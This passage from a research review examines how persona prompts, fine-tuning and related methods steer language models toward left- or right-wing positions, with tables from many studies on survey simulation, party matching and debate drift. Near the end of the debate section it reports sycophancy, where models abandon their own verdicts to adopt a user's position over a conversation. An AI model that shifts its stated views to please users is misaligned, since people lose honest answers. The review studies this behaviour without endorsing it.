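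They count the retreat as evidence against a pure sycophancy explanation, reasoning that a model that merely mirrors its instructions should go further when the instructions are stronger. This argument is weak if the questionnaire caused the retreat, because a model playing the revolutionary faithfully would then retreat too. The retreat also affects the comparison between left and right, because the remaining distance of 7.85 points was measured with the most radical persona. The milder one might have brought models even closer to the left-wing end.

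Another limit is that models had to choose one of five answers to every item. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose "neutral" 82 per cent of the time and Gemini only 6 per cent. A model that usually answers "neutral" scores near the centre, and a persona makes it take sides. Its displacement then reflects taking sides more often as well as a change of direction. Bućan and colleagues accept that the format may exaggerate steerability by turning mixed views into one-sided answers. To check whether the format suppresses refusals, they allowed DeepSeek to refuse, and it refused only 5 of 420 items. They ran this check on only one model, and it doesn't show how the same persona would affect an essay.

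### Which items move in the requested direction

Debevc and colleagues also gave their eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a persona for each corner of the Political Compass, written as either a short label or a description of several sentences. They measured attainment as the share of items on which a model's most probable answer points in the requested direction. Chance is again 0.50. These are the results for the largest model in each family.

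| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen3 32B, economic | Qwen3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (share of left or libertarian answers) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Libertarian right | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

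Both models came closer to the libertarian-left target than to the authoritarian-right one on both axes. So did all the smaller models except Gemma 3 1B, which scored 0.50 for every persona. On this measure, models came closer to the left target on social items too, unlike in the tests of commercial models.

In the same data, persona prompts moved Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B further right than left from their defaults. Every answer points to one side or the other, so a score of 0.77 for the right means 0.23 for the left. Gemma gave left-wing answers to 71 per cent of the economic items by default, 84 per cent as a left-wing libertarian and 23 per cent as a right-wing authoritarian, so it moved 13 points left and 48 points right. Qwen moved 12 points left and 34 right. On the social items, Gemma moved 24 points toward the libertarian end and 51 toward the authoritarian end, while Qwen moved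 20 and 44.

The shortfall on the economic right also depends on the kind of right-winger the persona describes. As a right-wing libertarian, Gemma gave right-wing answers to 85 per cent of the economic items, almost the same as its 84 per cent for the libertarian left. Qwen's figures were 76 and 79 per cent. Free markets are central to right-wing libertarianism, whereas an authoritarian nationalist may want to protect domestic industry, which an economic scale can count as left-wing. A score of 0.77 for the authoritarian right could therefore be closer than a score of 1 to how such people answer, but Debevc and colleagues had no human answers to compare it with.

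Coordinates also show a difference between how far a model moves and where it ends up. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis by default, +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. It moved 9.7 points right and only 4.7 left, but finished slightly closer to the left-hand end of the axis (2.6 points away) than to the right-hand end (3.1 points). Extreme personas also made its answers more stable across prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for the Marxist. Longer persona descriptions moved the larger models closer to the economic extremes, while models with fewer than 8 billion parameters responded similarly to long and short versions.

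Asking for centrist answers changed how strongly the models answered more than which side they took. With a centrist persona, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 21 per cent of economic items, down from 61 per cent by default. Its share of left-wing answers fell only from 71 to 64 per cent, and its share of libertarian answers on the social items stayed at about 70 per cent. A model's coordinate can therefore move toward the centre while most of its answers stay on the same side.

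### The authoritarian left

Models matched the authoritarian left-wing persona least well. Excluding Gemma 3 1B, they averaged 0.74 on economic items but only 0.48 on social items, slightly below chance. They adopted the persona's left-wing economic positions but mostly failed to move toward the authoritarian end on social items.

Refusals are an unlikely cause. When Debevc and colleagues had the models write out an answer before choosing an option, about 0.04 per cent of the authoritarian-left answers on social items were explicit refusals. The models nearly always took a position, but it often didn't fit the persona. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It also disagreed with "an eye for an eye", arguing that offenders should be reformed and that crime has social roots.

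Debevc and colleagues offer several possible causes without choosing between them. Authoritarian left-wing views may be rare in the training data, post-training may have altered them, or the quiz may define "authoritarian" in a way that doesn't fit the authoritarian left. Gemma's answer on race illustrates this last possibility, because a committed communist could give the same answer and still support a one-party state. The quiz's social axis also includes statements on religion and sex, and an authoritarian socialist need not be conservative about either.

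A follow-up by Bućan and colleagues supports that explanation. They wrote personas that combined an economic position with a position on state authority, including an authoritarian left-winger called the Vanguard Collectivist. GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen landed in all four requested quadrants, including the authoritarian left. As the Vanguard Collectivist, every model stayed clearly on the progressive side of the separate progress-tradition axis. The Political Compass Test has only one social axis, on which authoritarian answers about the state and progressive answers about morality can cancel out. The evidence is not conclusive, because these models are also much more capable than most of those Debevc and colleagues tested.

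The authoritarian left still seems harder to reach than the more familiar combinations. In the same follow-up, six of the seven models, all except Grok, finished on average 3 to 11 points closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two. When the personas combined economics with progress or tradition, all seven models came closer to the familiar pairings, by 6 to 13 points. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their default positions whichever combination the prompt specified. The questionnaire may contribute to these results, since some of its items count toward more than one axis.

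The unlabelled PersonaHub characters also left the authoritarian-left quarter relatively empty. When the researchers divided the compass into small squares and counted how many contained at least one character, that quarter was the least occupied for five of the seven models. For Qwen2.5 72B, characters occupied 21 per cent of the squares there, compared with 33 per cent in the authoritarian right and 56 per cent in the libertarian left. PersonaHub may contain few authoritarian socialists, so this is weaker evidence than the results of the direct requests. Together, though, the findings suggest that models' difficulty with a persona depends on which views it combines as well as on whether it is left or right.

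### Playing German party leaders

Real parties are better targets than the ends of a scale, which are artificial. For *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) used 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten state elections and one national election, together with the parties' official answers. They told ChatGPT 3.5 that it was the leader of a parliamentary group and gave the leader's name, party, gender, birth year and education. They scored its answers by the Wahl-O-Mat's own rule, which gives half credit for an answer one step away from the party's.

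| Party, from left to right | Match by default | Match as its leader | Change (points) | Best match as its leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 58.8% | 65.4% | +6.6 | Greens (67.1%) |
| Greens | 63.5% | 70.0% | +6.5 | Greens |
| SPD | 61.6% | 66.7% | +5.1 | Greens (68.2%) |
| FDP | 53.3% | 61.0% | +7.7 | FDP |
| CDU/CSU | 54.7% | 67.8% | +13.1 | CDU/CSU |
| AfD | 43.3% | 55.9% | +12.7 | CDU/CSU (63.8%) |

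Compared with the default, persona prompts raised the models' match with the three parties on the left by about 6 points on average, to 67 per cent, and with the three on the right by about 11 points, to 62 per cent. The economic results for commercial models also showed a larger gain on the right but a closer final match on the left.

The average combines very different results for parties on the right. When told to answer as Friedrich Merz, then leader of the CDU/CSU group, the model matched his party slightly better than it matched the SPD or Die Linke when playing their leaders. It clearly failed as the AfD's Alice Weidel, matching her party only 55.9 per cent of the time, when answering "neutral" to everything would match any party at least 50 per cent of the time. Its answers as Weidel were closer to both the CDU/CSU and the FDP than to the AfD.

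This could mean that the model resisted far-right positions, but it made a similar mistake on the left, where its answers as the leader of the SPD or Die Linke matched the Greens better than the leader's own party. ChatGPT 3.5 seems to have understood left-wing and right-wing politics in general better than each party's programme, and the AfD is far from the general idea of the right. Introducing the user as the politician gave similar results, with a 54.6 per cent match for the AfD. The model is several generations old, so these figures are better evidence of how the two measures diverge than of what a current assistant would do.

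The last table compares the directions of the results. The displacement entries for the open Gemma and Qwen models come from comparing their persona scores with their default scores.

| Study | What it measured | Moved further toward | Finished closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* | Displacement, seven open models | Right-authoritarian, in 13 of 14 comparisons | Not measured |
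| Bućan and colleagues, economic axis | Displacement and attainment, seven commercial models | Right | Left |
| Bućan and colleagues, social axis | Displacement and attainment, seven commercial models | Authoritarian | Authoritarian |
| Debevc and colleagues, largest two models | Attainment, with displacement derived from it | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
| Batzner and colleagues | Match with real parties, ChatGPT 3.5 | Right-wing parties | Left-wing parties on average, but also the CDU/CSU |

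## Are right-leaning, minority and mixed viewpoints harder to represent and sustain?

A persona prompt can move a model to the right end of a political scale without making it answer like right-wing people, who disagree with one another and rarely hold every right-wing view. A view can be hard to represent because it is right-leaning, because few people in a group hold it, or because it is rarely combined with a person's other views. For example, opposition to higher taxes is right-leaning but common, support for a total ban on abortion is rare among Democrats, and a liberal who wants more military spending holds two common views that rarely go together.

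Models, including recent ones, underrepresent minority views within groups and unusual combinations of views. Whether they represent Republicans worse than Democrats depends on the model and the question. The evidence on stability is more limited. It suggests that right-steered answers are less stable, but much of it comes from small models or indirect comparisons.

### Naming a group

Santurkar and colleagues ran an early test of whether naming a group makes a model answer like its members. They used 500 highly contentious questions from their Pew dataset and 22 groups, such as Republicans, Southerners and Jewish Americans. The prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a short biographical answer, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. The steerability score measures attainment:

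S = (1/|Q|) × Σ max A(q)

where A(q) is the alignment between the model's answers and the group's on question q, and "max" picks whichever of the three prompts worked best on that question.

This scoring favours the models, because a user wouldn't know in advance which prompt would work best. The gains were still modest. All but one of the models generally matched the groups more closely, but usually by a similar factor for every group, so the groups that a model matched best by default tended to remain its best matches. No gap between groups disappeared. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ended with the smallest gaps and adapted to liberals better than any other model did. A model from AI21 Labs adapted best to Southerners.

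Besides the political mismatch, all nine models were by default poor matches for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers, which are large groups with varied politics.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

Later researchers had models answer as individual survey respondents and checked each answer against what that person had said. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, using 2,457 Americans from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The prompts gave each person's race, gender, age, education, income, religion, ideology and party. The table shows attainment, measured by how often four models reproduced people's answers on whether the law should never, conditionally or always permit abortion.

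| Model | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1% | 39.6% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.3% | 32.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.7% | 52.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 59.8% | 34.9% |

DeepSeek and Llama did better on Democrats, while Qwen and GPT-4o did better on Republicans. Each pair contains one Chinese and one American model, so the developer's country does not explain the difference.

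GPT-4o could have scored higher for Republicans without modelling their views better. Qi and colleagues found that it underestimated how liberal Democrats were on abortion, and a model that gave everyone the middle answer would score well with whichever party chose that answer more often. Something like this seems to have happened, because Qwen, GPT-4o and Llama all matched exactly 35.60 per cent of the 920 self-described moderates. This would be unlikely unless the three models gave nearly all moderates the same answer.

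The Chinese half of the study had no data on party or ideology, but it produced a clearer case of the same problem. One question was whether a rich person deserves better medical services. Qwen2.5 matched the answers of 55 per cent of low-income respondents, while the other three models matched between 11 and 14 per cent. It did so by giving the same answer 99.89 per cent of the time when the prompt described someone with a low income. A model can therefore score well on a group by applying one stereotype to every member.

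Some of the difficulty with right-leaning views may come from a preference for answers that sound kind or inclusive. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) used two Llama models and GPT-4.1 mini to simulate 5,441 respondents to the same American survey. The simulated answers leaned toward the socially desirable option, such as more government help for people who cannot afford health insurance. Nine of the ten questions had a clearly desirable answer, and on all nine it was also the more left-leaning one, so the same error can be read as either politeness or a left lean.

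Chapala and colleagues then asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, and made some of the wording more neutral. For two of the three models, this brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the survey's. Rewording the questions should not have helped if the models simply couldn't represent right-leaning opinions. But the improvement varied between questions, and most of the average effects may not extend beyond the ten questions tested.

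### Disagreement within a group

Groups simulated by language models disagree much less than real ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares silicon samples, in which language models replace survey respondents, with the World Values Survey. It reports that the samples kept only about 24 per cent of the real spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation. The simulated spread was too small on every question. On a yes-or-no question, a loss of that size would turn a 50–50 split into roughly 98.5 to 1.5. But the models kept about 70 per cent of the spread in opinion on homosexuality in Singapore, so they can represent disagreement on at least some issues.

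Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the problem in much newer models. They gave each model the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The table compares the simulated public with the real one, and a value of 1 means the two are equal. The ranges cover all three surveys, except for GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered only one.

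| Measure, relative to real respondents | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.7 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

The last row follows from the two above it. For two parties of fixed size, R²/(1 − R²) is proportional to (G/S)², where R² is the share of variation that party explains, G is the gap between the parties and S is the spread within them. GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated respondents had more than twice the gap and less than half the spread of real respondents, so their R²/(1 − R²) was about 30 times as high. Their R² was 7.6 times as high. Both ratios can hold only if party explains about 10 per cent of the variation among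 real respondents and about 77 per cent among simulated ones. These percentages are approximate because the published ratios are averages over many questions.

GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions for each person in a single reply, whereas the other models answered them separately. This may have made its answers more consistent, so the table does not prove that it stereotypes more than the others. But the table gives no evidence that a more capable model solves the problem. It also pools the two parties, so it cannot show whether simulated Republicans lose more variety than simulated Democrats.

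### Views that seldom go together

The high correlations between unrelated issues mean that simulated publics contain too few people with mixed views. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested personas with such views. Each persona combined a group with a stance, such as "political liberal" with support for more military spending. They called a persona incongruous if people in the group were less likely than others to hold the stance in Pew's survey data.

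People with mixed views are fairly common. In one Pew survey, 44.5 per cent of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Seven models wrote 105,000 statements as these personas. GPT-4 labelled each statement as supporting the requested stance or its opposite, and its labels closely matched those of human judges. The scores below measure attainment, the percentage of statements that supported the requested stance.

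| Topic | Stance with no group named | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap between personas (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The three gaps average 9.7 points, the paper's main result. On politics, naming a group that fitted the stance barely changed the score, but naming one that conflicted with it lowered the score by about 16 points. The models could argue for the stance when the prompt named no group, so the conflicting label must have caused the drop. They sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical view even though the prompt asked for the opposite.

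Liu and colleagues also found that Llama 2 models trained with human feedback scored 90.3 on average, compared with 81.1 for versions trained only on example answers. The improvement was larger for stances associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men. The two sets of models were also trained on different data, so human feedback may not be the only cause.

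The models that followed personas best also tended to write the least varied statements. GPT-3.5 had the highest political score for incongruous personas, at 83.5, but its statements were the most alike. It may have reached the requested stance by repeating a few stock arguments.

A model's survey answers barely predicted which stances it could write well. Models were more steerable toward the stance they had favoured in multiple choice only 51.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Many steerability scores were near 100, so there was little variation to predict, but the result is still a reason not to infer from a model's default lean which stances it can write well.

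Newer commercial models can adopt some unusual combinations of views, including those of the authoritarian left, when a prompt spells them out, although most still match familiar combinations more closely. Bang and colleagues proposed a method in November 2026 that relies on such detailed prompts. Each simulated person receives a level of political engagement, a set of values, and statements such as "You are somewhat more conservative on taxes than people with similar politics." Less engaged simulated people depart from their party's line more often, as political scientists have found among real voters. The researchers then adjust the answers to match published survey totals.

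They scored each method by how much its correlations between questions differed from those in the real survey. They also measured reliability, the correlation between two independent answers from the same simulated person. On one survey, with reliability set at 90 per cent of the human level, their method gave Qwen an error of 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10.

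With GPT-6.1 Sol, the method had a lower error than the alternatives when the researchers matched overall survey totals (2.47 against 3.91), but a higher error when they matched each party's totals (2.22 against 1.91). It also needs a stated position on every issue, because a departure from the party line on one issue does not carry over to others. The models can express mixed views but seldom do so without detailed instructions.

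Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to solve the problem with training. Their method, QuirkyMind, combines a persona's written backstory with a numerical summary of it. During simulated conversations, one training step moves the model's internal representation toward the person's real answer and away from the other options, and another trains the model to state that answer. A small add-on then adapts the result to new tasks without changing the main model.

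On political questions, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 8B each reproduced 13.8 per cent of people's answers with a prompt alone. QuirkyMind raised this to 48.4, 30.8 and 47.2 per cent. On religion, all three models stayed below 20 per cent, and Llama's score fell from 19.2 to 18.5 per cent.

The political gains may be less impressive than they look. Three models are unlikely to score exactly 13.8 per cent unless they all gave the same stock answers regardless of persona. With a simpler version of the method, Llama and Qwen both averaged 30.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 23.6. Two runs scoring 13.8 and 47.2 would produce those figures, and 47.2 was also Mistral's final score. QuirkyMind may have moved the models from one set of stock answers to a more accurate set without teaching them to follow individual people. Chu and colleagues also do not separate liberals with conservative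 views from conservatives with liberal views, so we cannot tell from their results which mix is harder to represent.

### Repeated runs, rewordings and related questions

A model can express a position in one run and not in the next. Törnberg and Schimmel provide the most direct left-right comparison across repeated runs, changing only the stated identity of the asker. They repeated 500 questions for each of six models and measured how much the answers' distance from Democratic respondents varied over four runs. The standard deviation averaged 0.021 overall and 0.034 for the conservative asker. Each condition had the same number of questions, so the average for the other two (the progressive asker and no stated asker) must have been about 0.015, less than half the conservative figure.

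This noise was about a fifth the size of the rightward shift, too small to put the shift's direction in doubt. Most questions got the same answer in all four runs.

Some of the extra noise may come from measuring distance from Democrats. Suppose Democrats split 50/30/20 across three options ordered from left to right. A model that always picks the first or second option is 0.35 away from them, and one that always picks the third is 0.65 away. Switching between the first two options therefore doesn't change the measured distance, but switching between the last two changes it by 0.30. Counting how often the chosen option changed would be a fairer comparison.

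Debevc and colleagues, however, found that prompting with extreme personas made answers steadier across rewordings. The steadiest example they mention is a Marxist persona, but this one example does not show that left-wing personas are steadier, and any persona near the end of a scale has less room to vary.

How consistently a model answers related questions depends on the kind of right-winger it is asked to play. In the same tests, the largest Gemma model took the requested side on economic questions 77 per cent of the time as a right-wing authoritarian, less often than as a right-wing libertarian. As the authoritarian, it also chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 87 per cent of the time. At least 10 per cent of its answers were therefore strong answers on the wrong side, so hedging alone does not explain the inconsistency.

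Attempts to make simulated people less stereotyped can also make them less stable. Bang and colleagues tried increasing randomness, adding backstories and instructing the models not to follow a party line. With these methods, Qwen's repeated answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 15 to 18 per cent of pairs, compared with 8.1 per cent for real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. Some of the apparent variety within a party was therefore random. Gemma switched sides less often than people did under most of the methods. Rewording the questions lowered reliability for every kind of persona. These results combine Democrats and Republicans.

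### Long conversations and debates

Models can lose an assigned role as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues, who found substantial drift within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the original instruction has less influence as more text follows it. The paper also cites evidence that models eventually return to their default response patterns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a similar idea, that a model without a human partner settles into the character its training reinforced most.

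If political personas drift in the same way, a model that leans left by default should lose a right-wing persona faster than a left-wing one. There are no direct tests of this in long, ordinary conversations, and the closest evidence comes from debates between simulated partisans.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) had a simulated Republican, a simulated Democrat and a speaker with no assigned party repeatedly rate their own views from 0 to 10. The speaker with no party represented the model's default, and its ratings stayed stable. When the default favoured one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most toward it. When it favoured neither, both partisans moved toward the middle. On this evidence, personas drift toward the model's default, so left-wing personas should drift faster than right-wing ones in a model that leaned right.

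In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with five models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o mini. The debates lasted ten rounds and covered abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. A separate model scored each statement from 1 to 7. The Democratic and neutral agents mostly stayed near their opening positions, while the Republican agents moved toward the Democratic ones.

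Bandaru and colleagues also measured what happened in the closing statements:

R = (M − F) / (M − O)

where O is the opening score, M is the average during the debate and F is the final score. R is 1 if a speaker returns to the opening position and 0 if it stays at its mid-debate average. A negative value means that it moves even further from where it began. When the models knew that the debate was ending, R averaged 0.43 for neutral speakers, 0.09 for Democrats and −2.18 for Republicans. When the debate stopped without a closing statement, the Republican figure was −0.03.

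The direction of the Republican result is more reliable than its size. When a speaker's mid-debate average is close to its opening score, the denominator of R is nearly zero and R can become very large, so a few debates could account for much of the average R. The Republican was also effectively outnumbered, because the neutral speaker usually sided with the Democrat. That is unlikely to fully explain the result, since partisans in the 2024 study still drifted toward the model's default after the researchers removed the speaker with no party.

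Drift also depends on the other speakers in the conversation. When Bandaru and colleagues put speakers from the same party together, their views hardened on some topics. Users can have a similar influence, even on models with no assigned persona. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 five-turn conversations with ten models, and the model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5 per cent. In 44.0 per cent of the conversations where the user took a side, the model did not share the user's position at first but adopted it by the end. The published figures do not separate left-wing from right-wing users.

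If a model leans left by default, a right-wing persona talking to a left-wing user may be pushed left by both the user and the default, while a left-wing persona talking to a right-wing user would be pushed right by the user and left by the default. A fair test of political drift would give current models equally strong left-wing and right-wing personas and pair each with left-wing, right-wing and apolitical users.

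## Does retraining a model or altering its internal activity remove the gap?

When a persona prompt fails to bring a model to a right-wing position, the instruction may be too weak to override the model's training. Retraining and activation steering are stronger, and both can move a model's answers left or right. Neither clearly removes the asymmetry between the two directions. Small amounts of slanted training data have moved models further right than left, largely because the models started on the left. But models trained on real people's opinions learned left-wing profiles better than right-wing ones, most clearly in Switzerland. The studies of activation steering show movement in both directions but don't measure whether the shifts are equal.

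### Training on slanted text

Rozado made two political versions of GPT-3.5 with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. He trained LeftWingGPT on about 34,000 passages from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz. He trained RightWingGPT on about 32,000 passages from *National Review*, the economist Thomas Sowell and similar sources. Both training sets also included answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 had written from the matching political viewpoint.

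Both versions of GPT-3.5 moved to their intended sides on the orientation tests, and Rozado calls the effects symmetric. He does not report how far each moved from GPT-3.5's default. If they ended equally far from the centre, RightWingGPT must have moved further, because GPT-3.5 started on the left.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied parliamentary votes, needed far less data in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics. Then they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers that took one side on one topic. GPT-4 labelled the retrained models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and each model's score was its average label.

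The largest possible shift on this scale is 2, and some rightward shifts came close to that, especially for GPT-3.5 on economic questions. The training also affected answers on other topics. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science.

A model can move nearly 2 points to the right only if it starts near −1, which leaves almost no room to move left. Bućan and colleagues make the same point about persona prompts. The test probably exaggerated the starting lean, because its prompt asked for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology", which pushed even the untrained models to take a side.

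Immigration is the exception, because Llama 2 started close to neutral on it and had room to move in either direction. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, its immigration score fell to about −0.7. Training on 100 right-leaning answers barely changed the score, which rose only slowly as Chen and colleagues added more. A ceiling effect cannot explain that difference. Perhaps left-wing views on gender and immigration are more closely linked in the model's original training text than right-wing views are. But this is one topic and one small, old model, and the same 100 right-leaning answers moved the model well to the right on race and the economy.

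A newer experiment, using a model that started near neutral, found almost equal shifts in both directions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) tested whether models with left-wing or right-wing fine-tuning also preferred the matching literal direction, in choices such as left or right and port or starboard. The original model chose the right-hand option 46.8 per cent of the time. The right-trained versions averaged 54.4 per cent, a shift of 7.6 points, and the left-trained versions averaged 40.6 per cent, a shift of 6.2 points. Choices between east and west, which have no political association, stayed at about 50 per cent. The test measures word associations, not policy views, so it is only indirect evidence about political steering.

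### Comparing retrained models with members of Congress

These experiments mainly measured displacement. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, instead measured attainment by comparing models with real politicians. They trained three small models (Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) to take each of five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. The training material included politicians' statements and party manifestos.

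They then asked each model whether it would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress. From its answers they calculated an ideology score between 0 (progressive) and 1 (conservative), as they had done for members of Congress. The distance from the target group is

z = (p − h) / s

where p is the model's score, h is the average score of the politicians in that group, and s is their standard deviation. A positive z means that the model is to the right of the group. The table averages the size of z, ignoring its sign, over the three models.

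| Target group | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| Left-wing | 2.17 | 0.91 |
| Centre | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Right-wing | 1.85 | 1.49 |
| Conservative right | 1.01 | 0.74 |

The fine-tuned models' average error was 1.15 standard deviations for the two left-wing groups and 1.11 for the two right-wing groups, so it was not larger on the right. With a prompt alone, all three models went too far left when imitating the ordinary left-wing group and too far right when imitating the ordinary right-wing group. Fine-tuning reduced that exaggeration but left all three progressive models to the right of real progressives.

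The models could have done fairly well on this test by following party lines, because Paschalides and colleagues told them each bill sponsor's party. Predicting one person's views on unfamiliar questions is harder.

### One model for each person

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. The prompt gave only a nationality, so each model could learn the politics of its person or party only from their answers. The researchers then measured attainment by testing each model on questions left out of its training.

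| | Swiss candidates | German parties | US voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the training answers | Smartvote | Wahl-O-Mat | American National Election Studies |
| Training questions for each model | 48 | 646–760 | 67 |
| Test questions | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| Possible answers | Yes, no | Yes, neutral, no | Yes, neutral, no |
| Score expected from random answers | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
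| Magistral 24B | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

The scores are macro-F1 percentages. For each possible answer, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is how often the model was right when it gave that answer, and R is how often the model predicted that answer when the person gave it. Averaging F1 over the possible answers stops a model from scoring well by always giving the most common one.

Training had two stages. The first was supervised training on examples that each contained a question, an argument and an answer. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote arguments for and against each proposal in the Swiss and American data, while the German data included the parties' own explanations.

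The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model answered each question eight times, writing a short rationale before each answer, and each attempt earned

reward = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + correct

"Format" counts correctly placed layout markers, up to four, and "length" is a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which the rationale misses a target length. "Correct" is 1 if the answer matches the person's and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the eight attempts and makes the above-average attempts more likely.

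Training can reverse a model's position. Llama 3.1 8B at first rejected the claim that it isn't a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others. After training on the answers of a right-wing American, it accepted the claim, and its answer was that some inequality encourages hard work, provided that everyone has the basic necessities.

Llama still learned right-wing and centrist profiles less well than left-wing ones. The gap was clearest in Switzerland, where Llama predicted Social Democrats and Greens better than candidates from the two centre parties or the right-wing FDP and Swiss People's Party. The pattern was similar but weaker in the United States. In Germany, the left and centre scored about the same, and the right did relatively well.

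More training data may explain the better German result. When Berdoz and colleagues varied the number of training questions, accuracy rose most for the far-right AfD. They suggest this is because the AfD's positions were furthest from the model's own. Enough data might therefore close much of the gap, although German parties also differ from Swiss candidates in that their positions are well publicised and they supply their own arguments.

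Neutral answers account for part of the American gap, because the model was worst at predicting them and right-wing respondents gave them most often. Across the 21 voters, the correlation between the share of neutral answers and the F1 score was −0.59. Removing those answers raised every group's score, but the right still scored lower than the left. Some of the neutral answers came from the researchers' coding, which treated replies such as "about half the time" as neutral. Neutral answers cannot explain the Swiss gap, because Swiss candidates could answer only yes or no.

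### Flipping every answer

A left-leaning model might learn right-wing profiles poorly because of its own lean, or because right-wing profiles are harder to predict from a limited set of answers. Berdoz and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by reversing every Swiss candidate's answers, in both the training and the test questions, and retraining Llama. The reversal turned right-wing candidates' profiles into roughly left-wing ones, and vice versa.

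The flipped right-wing profiles were easier to learn than the unflipped ones, but still harder than the original left-wing profiles. The flipped left-wing profiles became about as hard to learn as the original right-wing ones. If the model's lean were the whole cause, the flipped right-wing profiles should have become about as easy to learn as the original left-wing ones. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that left-wing profiles may be intrinsically easier to model.

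A simple calculation makes that conclusion less certain. Suppose a profile's score is its basic predictability plus or minus b, the effect of the model's lean, and flipping changes only the sign of b.

| | Original answers | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing profiles | L + b | L − b |
| Right-wing profiles | R − b | R + b |

Flipped left-wing profiles scored about the same as original right-wing ones, so L − b ≈ R − b, which means that left-wing and right-wing profiles are about equally predictable (L ≈ R). But flipped right-wing profiles scored below original left-wing ones, so R + b < L + b, which means that right-wing profiles are less predictable (R < L). The two results conflict unless the difference between L and R is small. The lean may affect the two groups differently, or one result may be partly due to chance.

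Chance is a serious possibility with so few candidates. Each political group had six candidates with 12 test questions each, or 72 answers per group. If a model gets about 70 per cent of them right and the answers are independent, a difference of up to about 15 percentage points between two groups' accuracy could easily be chance. Berdoz and colleagues averaged eight runs, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't add candidates or questions.

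Flipping also doesn't always produce a typical left-winger. An FDP candidate who favours free markets and liberal social policies becomes someone who favours state intervention and traditional social policies. Persona experiments suggest that such combinations are harder for models to represent, which may be why some flipped right-wing profiles stayed difficult.

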